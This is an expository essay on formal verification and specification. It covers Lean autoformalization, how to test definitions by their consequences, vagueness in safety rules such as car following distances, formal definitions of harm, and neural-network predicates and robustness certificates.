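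AI systems that read ordinary language can compare S with Q without writing S′, so the argument doesn't rule them out. But their verdict is an unproved judgement, and people have to decide whether to trust it. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that turns research papers into Lean and involves each paper's author in the process, on the grounds that only the author knows what a statement is meant to say.

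People can check thoroughly whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning if they have the time. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a difficult theorem in quantum computing. The research team and one of the people who originally proved the theorem then traced every definition in its statement back to Lean's most basic terms, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions.

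### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have been sceptical about formal verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and using its proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's release. One of its main objections is that someone still has to check the definitions.

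They point to Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube it gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A picture frame made of four mitred pieces gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Euler had assumed, without saying so, that a solid has no holes or cavities. They say mathematicians needed about another hundred years of counterexamples to arrive at a rigorous definition.

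DeMillo and Lipton argue that a formal definition doesn't remove the need for such debates. A definition complex enough for an open problem can contain hidden mistakes, and an AI system may then give a perfect proof of the wrong theorem. The Goldbach experiment shows that this can happen. They also predict that the definitions of truly interesting theorems will never settle, so attempts to verify them will always fail. The Riemann proof is a clear counterexample to that prediction.

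They also doubt the proof checkers. In the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about number sequences, and an independent checker missed the error too. The checks of the Riemann proof addressed this objection more directly. The Lean community blog reports that two of the checkers had been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. But none of this guards against a wrong definition, so the objection still has force there.

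*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees with the 1979 paper that acceptance is a social process, but disagrees about where that process would lead. It says that by 2026 people trusted the checker's verdict, and the question had become whether the formal statement expresses the intended meaning.

### Testing a definition by its consequences

The best reply to DeMillo and Lipton is that a proof checker can also help test definitions. If a definition is right, certain familiar facts should follow from it, and people can try to prove those facts with the checker.

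Suppose Euler had used Lean, defined a polyhedron as any solid with flat faces, and tried to prove his formula. He would have failed, because the picture frame satisfies the definition but not the formula. While looking for the problem, he might well have found his unstated assumption. In this case, formal checking could have sped up a process that took mathematicians a century.

The test can miss a definition that is too narrow. If Euler had defined a polyhedron as a box with six faces, his formula would have been easy to prove. He could have caught this mistake by also trying to prove that a pyramid is a polyhedron. A good set of tests therefore includes both examples that should fit the definition and examples that shouldn't.

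Even small changes to a definition can show up this way. A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, that combines two elements. It has an identity, which leaves other elements unchanged, and each element has an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. In *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lee (2026) points out that Lean's definition only requires each inverse to work from the left, because one can prove that it also works from the right.

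Now suppose someone writes a definition in which the identity only has to work from the left and the inverse only from the right. It looks just as good, but it allows the rule that combining x with y always gives y. Under this rule, any element e is an identity from the left, since combining e with y gives y. It is also an inverse from the right for every element, since combining x with e gives e. But combining anything with x gives x, so only e has an inverse from the left. An attempt to prove that inverses work on both sides would fail and reveal the mistake.

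The same idea supports the Riemann statement. Mathlib contains a proof that its version of ζ has the value π²/6 at 2, matching Euler's famous result. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to give that value. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) mentions an automatic method that scores a formal statement partly by probing its consequences.

People still have to judge whether the consequences are right, but this is much easier than judging the definition directly. Few people can see at a glance whether a page of code defines ζ correctly, whereas many mathematicians know what ζ(2) should be.

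### What carries over to harm

A robot company can copy much of what the Lean community did. It can keep the 50-newton rule and all its definitions in a short, separate file that the AI agents writing the proof cannot change. People who gain nothing from the robot's approval can write and review the file, and a tool can confirm that the finished proof is about exactly that rule.

Reviewers should also check what default value each function in a specification returns when there is no right answer. Suppose the robot must slow down when the nearest person is within two metres. If its sensors detect nobody, there is no nearest person, and the software may return a very large distance. A robot with a covered camera could then drive through a crowd at full speed without breaking the rule as written.

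Testing consequences carries over less well. The company could try to prove that no robot ever startles anyone into the road. The force limit doesn't imply this, so the attempt would fail and expose the gap, but someone would have to think of startled pedestrians first. Mathematicians can test a new definition of ζ against many results they all accept, but nobody has a comparable set of accepted facts about harm.

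A completed proof is also much weaker evidence that a specification is right. Nobody can change the finite simple groups to make the classification true, so if the list omits one, the proof fails. But engineers design a robot to satisfy its specification, and they can adjust the motors and brakes until the 50-newton rule can be proved, whether or not the rule prevents harm.

Mathematicians also agree about errors once they see them. Anyone who notices the 0 in the Fermat statement can quickly convince other mathematicians that it is a mistake. But if a panel splits evenly on whether a brief fright counts as harm, even careful reading won't show whether a definition that leaves it out is wrong.

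## Whether a vague constraint can be verified

If a panel splits evenly on whether a pedestrian's brief fright counts as harm, its members may be missing a fact. If they learned that the pedestrian couldn't sleep for a month afterwards, they might all agree. But they might know everything relevant and still disagree, because the word "harm" has no settled application to such cases. A word with such borderline cases is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him to the nearest millimetre wouldn't settle whether he is tall.

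Engineers need to know whether a case is unclear because they lack information or because a word in the constraint is vague. Better sensors or a better world model can supply missing information, but vagueness requires a decision about how to use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people can waste effort on a question that has no answer or give up on one that does.

### A paradox that a proof checker would accept

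Vague words cause trouble in logic. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, describes the sorites paradox, which starts from the premises that a million grains of sand make a heap and that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second premise repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

The same argument works for the distance between two cars. Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second (72 km/h):

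1. A gap of 50 metres is safe.
2. If a gap is safe, a gap one centimetre shorter is also safe.
3. After 5,000 steps, a gap of zero is safe.

A proof checker would accept this argument, because the conclusion follows from the premises. If engineers wrote both premises into a specification, a car touching the one in front would comply. If they added that a gap of zero is unsafe, the specification would contradict itself, and in ordinary logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

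Ordinary logic therefore requires a particular centimetre at which "safe" becomes "unsafe", though no driver could say which one. Mahtani lists three popular responses. On the epistemic theory, the line exists but nobody can discover where it is. Supervaluationists consider every reasonable place to draw the line. On the degree theory, a statement can be partly true.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

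Even a word that seems precise today may turn out to have borderline cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this possibility in 1945. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes him as saying that people cannot completely foresee the conditions in which they will use most empirical concepts. More exact rules can reduce the vagueness people know about, but they can't rule out a case that nobody has imagined.

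The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. Bix (1991) uses the rule "No vehicles in the park" to explain Hart's view that legal rules have a core of plain meaning. A lorry is plainly a vehicle, but nobody had to decide whether a delivery robot was one when Hart published *The Concept of Law* in 1961.

Suppose regulators decide that a safe gap at 20 metres per second is 40 metres. Later, lorries start to travel in groups linked by radio, so that they all brake at once. A gap of ten metres may now be safe for them. We can still check exactly whether a lorry follows the rule, but the regulators never considered whether the rule was right for linked lorries.

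### From a traffic rule to a number

German law requires drivers to keep far enough from the vehicle ahead that they can generally stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes driving manoeuvres and a verifier checks them. The system puts traffic rules in the verifier because a model that reads them in a prompt may interpret them ambiguously. The formal version of the distance rule assumes a limit on how hard each vehicle can brake, with a higher limit for the vehicle in front.

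Given such assumptions, physics supplies a number. A vehicle travelling at speed v that slows by a metres per second every second stops within v²/2a. If both vehicles travel at v and the one behind reacts after t seconds, it needs a gap of at least

vt + v²/(2a_behind) − v²/(2a_ahead).

If v is 20, t is one second and a_ahead is 10, the first and last terms cancel, leaving 200/a_behind. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres, and one that can brake at only 5 needs 40.

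Engineers can measure how hard a particular car can brake. But someone has to decide how much tyre wear and how slow a reaction the rule should allow for, and whether stopping one centimetre behind the other car counts as stopping "safely". The word "generally" also leaves room for exceptions.

### A 35-metre gap under four treatments

Suppose people could reasonably set the minimum safe gap anywhere between 1 and 2.5 seconds of travel, which is 20 to 50 metres at 20 metres per second. A car that keeps a gap of 35 metres is then safe by some reasonable standards and unsafe by others.

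With a sharp threshold, whether the car complies depends on where the threshold is set. A 35-metre gap fails a 40-metre rule by 5 metres and passes a 30-metre rule by 5. Signal temporal logic, a language for rules about quantities that change over time, measures this margin. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes it as an advantage that such logics measure how robustly a car complies as well as flagging violations. For the rule "always keep at least 40 metres", the margin for a whole trip is the smallest margin at any moment. If that measured margin is 5 metres and the sensors are never wrong by more than 2, the car complied. But the margin doesn't measure how safe people would consider the gap, which also depends on speed. A car covers 5 metres in a quarter of a second at 20 metres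 per second and in a full second at 5 metres per second.

Under supervaluationism, a gap is safe only if it is safe under every admissible threshold, and unsafe only if it is unsafe under every one. A 35-metre gap is borderline because it passes a 20-metre threshold but fails a 50-metre one. The theory's answer to the sorites paradox is that the second premise is false, because under each threshold some centimetre makes the difference between safe and unsafe, although no single centimetre does so under all of them.

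A degree theorist might let the degree to which "safe" is true rise evenly from 0 at 20 metres to 1 at 50. At 35 metres the degree is (35 − 20)/(50 − 20), or 0.5. Someone might instead assign probabilities to the definitions. If every threshold from 20 to 50 metres is equally likely, the probability that a 35-metre gap meets the threshold is also 0.5.

| Treatment | Verdict on 35 metres | What a proof could establish |
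|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 40 metres | Unsafe, by 5 metres | The gap never falls below 40 metres |
| Threshold of 30 metres | Safe, by 5 metres | The gap never falls below 30 metres |
| Every admissible threshold | Borderline | The gap never falls below 50 metres, so it is safe on every admissible definition |
| Degrees of truth | Safe to degree 0.5 | The degree never falls below, say, 0.9, which means 47 metres |
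| Probability over definitions | Safe with probability 0.5 | The trip complies with definitions that have a total probability of, say, 0.9, which also means 47 metres |
| Learned predicate | Whatever a trained network answers | The car never keeps a gap that the network classifies as unsafe |

In each of the first five rows, the proof is of a minimum gap in metres, and a verifier can handle all five equally well. The treatments differ in how people choose the minimum and what they may conclude from the proof. Only the proof for 50 metres gives a result that everyone in the dispute has to accept.

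### Why the two scores of 0.5 differ

A degree of 0.5 means that the gap is half safe, and no further fact would change that. A probability of 0.5 means that half the weight falls on definitions that make the gap entirely safe and half on definitions that make it entirely unsafe. If a court rules that "safe" means 40 metres, the probability drops to 0, but neither number is the chance of a crash.

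The scores also combine differently. In the usual version of the degree theory, "A and B" gets the lower of the two degrees, "A or B" gets the higher, and "not A" gets 1 minus the degree of A. A 30-metre gap is safe to degree 0.33, which gives the following results:

| Statement | Degree | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 35 metres is safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 35 metres is safe and not safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| 35 metres is safe or not safe | 0.5 | 1 |
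| 35 metres is unsafe but 30 metres is safe | 0.33 | 0 |

The last row is a serious problem for specifications built from degrees of truth. No reasonable definition makes the longer gap unsafe and the shorter one safe, yet the theory gives that combination a truth value of one third. Probabilities avoid this mistake because the same threshold applies to both gaps.

To calculate the probability that two vague constraints both hold, however, we need to know how their definitions are related. Suppose the car's gap is "safe" with probability 0.5 and its speed is "appropriate" with probability 0.5. The probability that both hold is 0.25 if the two definitions are independent. It is 0.5 if people who are strict about gaps are equally strict about speed, and 0 if the people who are stricter about gaps are correspondingly more lenient about speed. A program can also calculate the wrong probability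 by drawing a new threshold for each part of a trip. If the car keeps 35 metres on ten stretches of road, the probability that all ten gaps are safe is still 0.5, because one definition applies to the whole trip. Ten independent draws would give about 0.001.

The score also depends on the choice of distribution. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates "tall" with a threshold drawn from a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the threshold for a safe gap follows a bell curve centred on 35 metres, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, a 35-metre gap still scores 0.5, but a 40-metre gap scores 0.84, compared with 0.67 when all thresholds are equally likely. A company that advertises "safe with probability 0.84" should therefore say where its distribution came from, and a survey of drivers would be a better source than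 a convenient formula.

### The range has no sharp edges either

The range from 20 to 50 metres was itself a choice, and it isn't clear that demanding 2.6 seconds, or 52 metres, would be unreasonable. "Admissible threshold" seems to have borderline cases of its own. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning. According to the encyclopedia, the problem is that higher-order vagueness seems to force people to draw a sharp line somewhere.

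A proof needs a precise threshold, but engineers can set it conservatively, well away from the disputed cases. If everyone agrees that a gap of 60 metres is safe at a given speed, engineers can prove that the gap never falls below 60 metres at that speed.

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are five metres long and travel at 20 metres per second, one lane carries 1,800 cars an hour with gaps of 35 metres, about 1,300 with gaps of 50 metres and about 1,100 with gaps of 60 metres.

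It also requires a direction in which every step is clearly safer. Suppose a second rule forbids cars to obstruct traffic, and the largest acceptable gap could be anything from 40 to 60 metres. To satisfy both rules on every reading, a car would need a gap of at least 50 metres and at most 40, which is impossible. Someone then has to choose between the readings, and a proof that the car follows the chosen one doesn't establish that the choice was right.

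### Language models that formalise traffic law

For years, researchers have been translating traffic laws into logic, including rules on safe distances and overtaking. Language models now do some of this work. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) is about turning traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) is about deriving requirements for particular driving scenarios from laws and regulations.

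*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) starts from a goal, such as merging into heavy traffic. A language model lists conditions for achieving it, merges duplicates, translates the conditions into logic and looks for combinations that are necessary or sufficient. The team used formalised German traffic regulations and physical principles as reference material, and extended both with ChatGPT.

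The translations can lose much of a condition's meaning. "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" became a rule that a vehicle does not collide if it has safe distances in front and behind and isn't changing lanes. A car skidding on ice can meet those conditions and still hit a wall. For "Sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely", the model wrote that safe distances exist whenever traffic isn't dense. But a driver can tailgate on a nearly empty road. The scenario also involved dense traffic, which the rule doesn't cover.

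In a second scenario, the goal was to keep a constant speed on a motorway. The model found two sufficient sets of conditions. Both included an attentive driver in control, a legal speed and enough friction. The first also required that there be no obstacles, and the second that traffic conditions not change suddenly. According to the second set, a car could keep a constant speed even with a fallen tree across its lane.

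Rehan and colleagues' own examples don't support their conclusion that the model keeps the meaning intact. The planned checks for syntax, logical consistency and safety might catch some errors, but not necessarily the rule about light traffic, which contradicts nothing until someone describes the tailgater. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, which is much weaker than current models, so it is weak evidence of how well a newer one would translate. It still shows why a person should test each rule on cases before anyone proves that a car obeys it.

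### A formal definition of harm

Gaps between cars have an obvious unit of measurement, but harm doesn't. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, nevertheless give a formal definition. It uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned, and there is a default utility, d, which represents what the person could expect. An event harms the person if two conditions hold:

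- **H1:** The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- **H2:** The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Strict harm also requires a third condition:

- **H3:** The alternative would not have led to a worse outcome.

To test whether an event caused an outcome, one replaces the event with the alternative and checks whether the outcome changes. One may hold other variables at their actual values, which matters when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. Without the heart attack, he would have died anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the test identifies the heart attack as the cause.

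In their main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path on a motorway. It will crash in 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob suffers a minor injury. No injury has utility 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the stationary car 0. If d is 1, the definition applies as follows:

1. Bob's utility is 0.5, which is below 1, so H1 holds.
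2. Suppose the car had not steered into the fence, and hold fixed the fact that it did not hit the stationary car. Bob would have been unhurt, so H2 holds and the car harmed him.
3. In reality, not steering would have led to the worse crash, with utility 0. H3 therefore fails, and the harm was not strict.

Bob disagrees. He says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option, and he is right about his driving, then H3 is true and the car did strictly harm him. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options the car had, but it doesn't determine who is right.

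In a vague case, whether an event counts as harm can depend on the default utility, d. Suppose a robot briefly frightens a pedestrian, lowering their utility from 1 to 0.97. If d is 1, because people can expect to walk undisturbed, the robot harmed the pedestrian. If d is 0.95, because some disturbance is normal on a city street, it did not. A panel that disagrees about whether a fright is harm would presumably disagree about d as well. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing d, and regard this flexibility as a strength. Young argued that no specification of harm can be complete. This definition is complete, but only after someone has chosen the variables, the options, the utilities and the default. A proof that a robot never harms anyone would therefore hold only relative to those choices.

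### Objections to the definition

Richens, Beard and Thompson, who proposed a rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), object that this one finds harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him, even though he would have died either way. H3 doesn't help, because the actual outcome and the alternative are equally bad. The objection is strong, because the freedom to hold variables fixed gave the right answer about the heart attack but gives a strange one here.

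In another example, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve robs Bob because he has no club to scare her off. Under the definition, Alice harmed Bob. In a third example, Alice steals money from Bob and someone else pays him back. Bob ends up at his default utility, so the theft does not count as harm under the definition.

The later journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* replies that these objections confuse harm with blame. A forest fire can harm people without being to blame, and Alice can cause Bob to be worse off without doing wrong. That is a reasonable way to use "harm", but a safety specification usually has to determine responsibility too. A rule that a robot must never harm anyone would be very demanding if it covered every failure to prevent a robbery.

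The rival definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If a doctor prescribes a standard drug and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, the obvious default is to prescribe that drug, and the comparison then shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that one should choose the default to suit the question, which here would be no treatment. So both definitions leave an important choice to the user, who has to set the default utility in Beckers and colleagues' definition and the default action in Richens and colleagues'.

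Deciding whether harm occurred under Beckers and colleagues' definition is also computationally intractable in general, because it may require trying every alternative and every set of variables to hold fixed. They expect most practical models to be small, but Richens and colleagues point out that even a simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a different problem with definitions that compare what would have happened to each patient under two treatments. In their invented example, tuberculosis patients can have one of six outcomes, from death (1) to a complete cure without side effects (6).

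| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Between half and two thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and between half and two thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. Trials can't give exact figures because nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments. If the outcomes under different treatments are independent, the figures are 58%, 58% and 69%. A doctor who always switches to the option that helps more patients than it hurts would keep moving from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing. A specification that forbids any option when a less harmful one is available would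 forbid all three.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can't produce a circle. If each outcome's number is its utility, every treatment here has an average of 3.5. Their objection doesn't apply directly to the definition by Beckers and colleagues, which includes a default utility. But averages can miss part of what people often mean by harm, because a treatment that kills one patient and saves another may have the same average as one that does neither. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that if "first, do no harm" means providing a due standard of care, we can't simply equate the harm in that maxim with counterfactual harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's internal model of cause and effect, which may differ from the model its users would choose.

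### Putting a neural network inside the specification

Instead of writing a definition, engineers can use a learned predicate, as at level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a language for such specifications. They wanted to verify that a car slows down whenever a stop sign appears, but nobody can describe every possible image of a stop sign in terms of pixels. So they let one network, g, detect stop signs and another, f, control the car. The property becomes

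**if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"**

for every image x. The verifier turns each neuron of both networks into an equation and searches for an image on which g answers "yes" and f does anything but decelerate. If no such image exists, the property holds.

Xie and colleagues tested a simpler property, that a classifier gives the right label whenever a detector recognises a particular traffic sign or handwritten digit. For ten kinds of German traffic sign, the verifier proved this property for every network they tried. For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. The networks were tiny, and the traffic sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers suspect the low resolution explains the successful proofs.

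What has someone proved about real stop signs? If the property holds, the car can fail to slow down for a sign only when g misses it. Hence

**P(car does not slow down | stop sign) ≤ P(g answers "no" | stop sign).**

If g misses 2% of stop signs, the car might drive past 20 in every 1,000 without violating the specification. If g always answered "no", any car would satisfy it. False alarms make the specification too strict. If g reports a stop sign in one of every 1,000 images without one and the car processes ten images a second, the car has to brake unnecessarily about every 100 seconds.

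Xie and colleagues recommend training the two networks on different data, preferably with different designs, to avoid systematic errors, and suggest that regulators might supply the detectors. But if snow hides a sign from both networks, the proof still succeeds. They also propose a further network that recognises whether an image resembles the training data, so that the proof can exclude images that do not. But such images may occur on a real road, and the proof guarantees nothing about them.

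A network's score can also mix vagueness with ignorance. Suppose a network learns "safe gap" from the verdicts of many drivers. It may output 0.5 for a clearly visible gap of 35 metres because drivers disagree about such gaps. In thick fog, it may also output 0.5 because its input doesn't show whether the gap is 15 metres or 60. Radar would measure the gap in fog, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between drivers. A specification that counts every score above 0.5 as "safe" treats both cases the same way, and leaves the boundary between safe and unsafe gaps to be set by training.

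Later work has broadened such specifications, but they still depend on the network. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) takes its concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, so there is no need to train a new detector for each concept. A specification might require that whenever a classifier predicts "truck", the image scores higher for "metallic" than for "furry". Requiring this of all inputs turned out to be too strong, so the proofs cover only selected regions of the network's internal representation. Such a proof shows that the classifier agrees with CLIP in those regions, but CLIP may be wrong there.

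Verification is also computationally hard. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, study systems in which a network estimates the probability of each symbol, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and a logical part uses those estimates to calculate the probability of a conclusion. Exact verification that small changes to the input don't change the answer is NP^#P-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They therefore calculate approximate bounds, which scale better but may be too loose to prove some true properties.

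### A certificate that people disagreed with

An older experiment shows how a correct proof about a network can fail to match human judgement. A small change to an image, sometimes too small for people to notice, can make a classifier label it differently. Researchers responded by proving that certain classifiers keep the same label for every change below a given size. They used this size limit as a formal substitute for "too small to change what the image shows".

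Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested that substitute on handwritten digits. One classifier came with a proof that, for 87% of test images, it gives the correct original label even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). The team looked for changes within this limit that would make people see a different digit, such as a 5 instead of a 3, and then asked 40 people to label the results.

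On 100 images that a program had altered, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The proof was correct, but the specification required the classifier to ignore changes that led people to label the images differently.

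Most of this mismatch comes from a misplaced boundary in the specification, not from vagueness in the concept. The concept was fairly clear, since all 40 people gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 88% of the hand-altered ones. Classifiers trained to withstand larger changes also did worse on the altered images, so training to satisfy the specification increased the mismatch.

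A perfect measure of distance would solve the problem by always putting two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as recognising digits perfectly. Given the measure and one labelled example of each digit, a program could give any new image the label of the nearest example and never be wrong. The result rules out only an easy way to build a perfect measure. Engineers can still certify a classifier for changes so small that they never turn one digit into another. People would agree with that certificate, but it wouldn't cover the many larger changes, such as moving a digit slightly to the left, that they also consider harmless.
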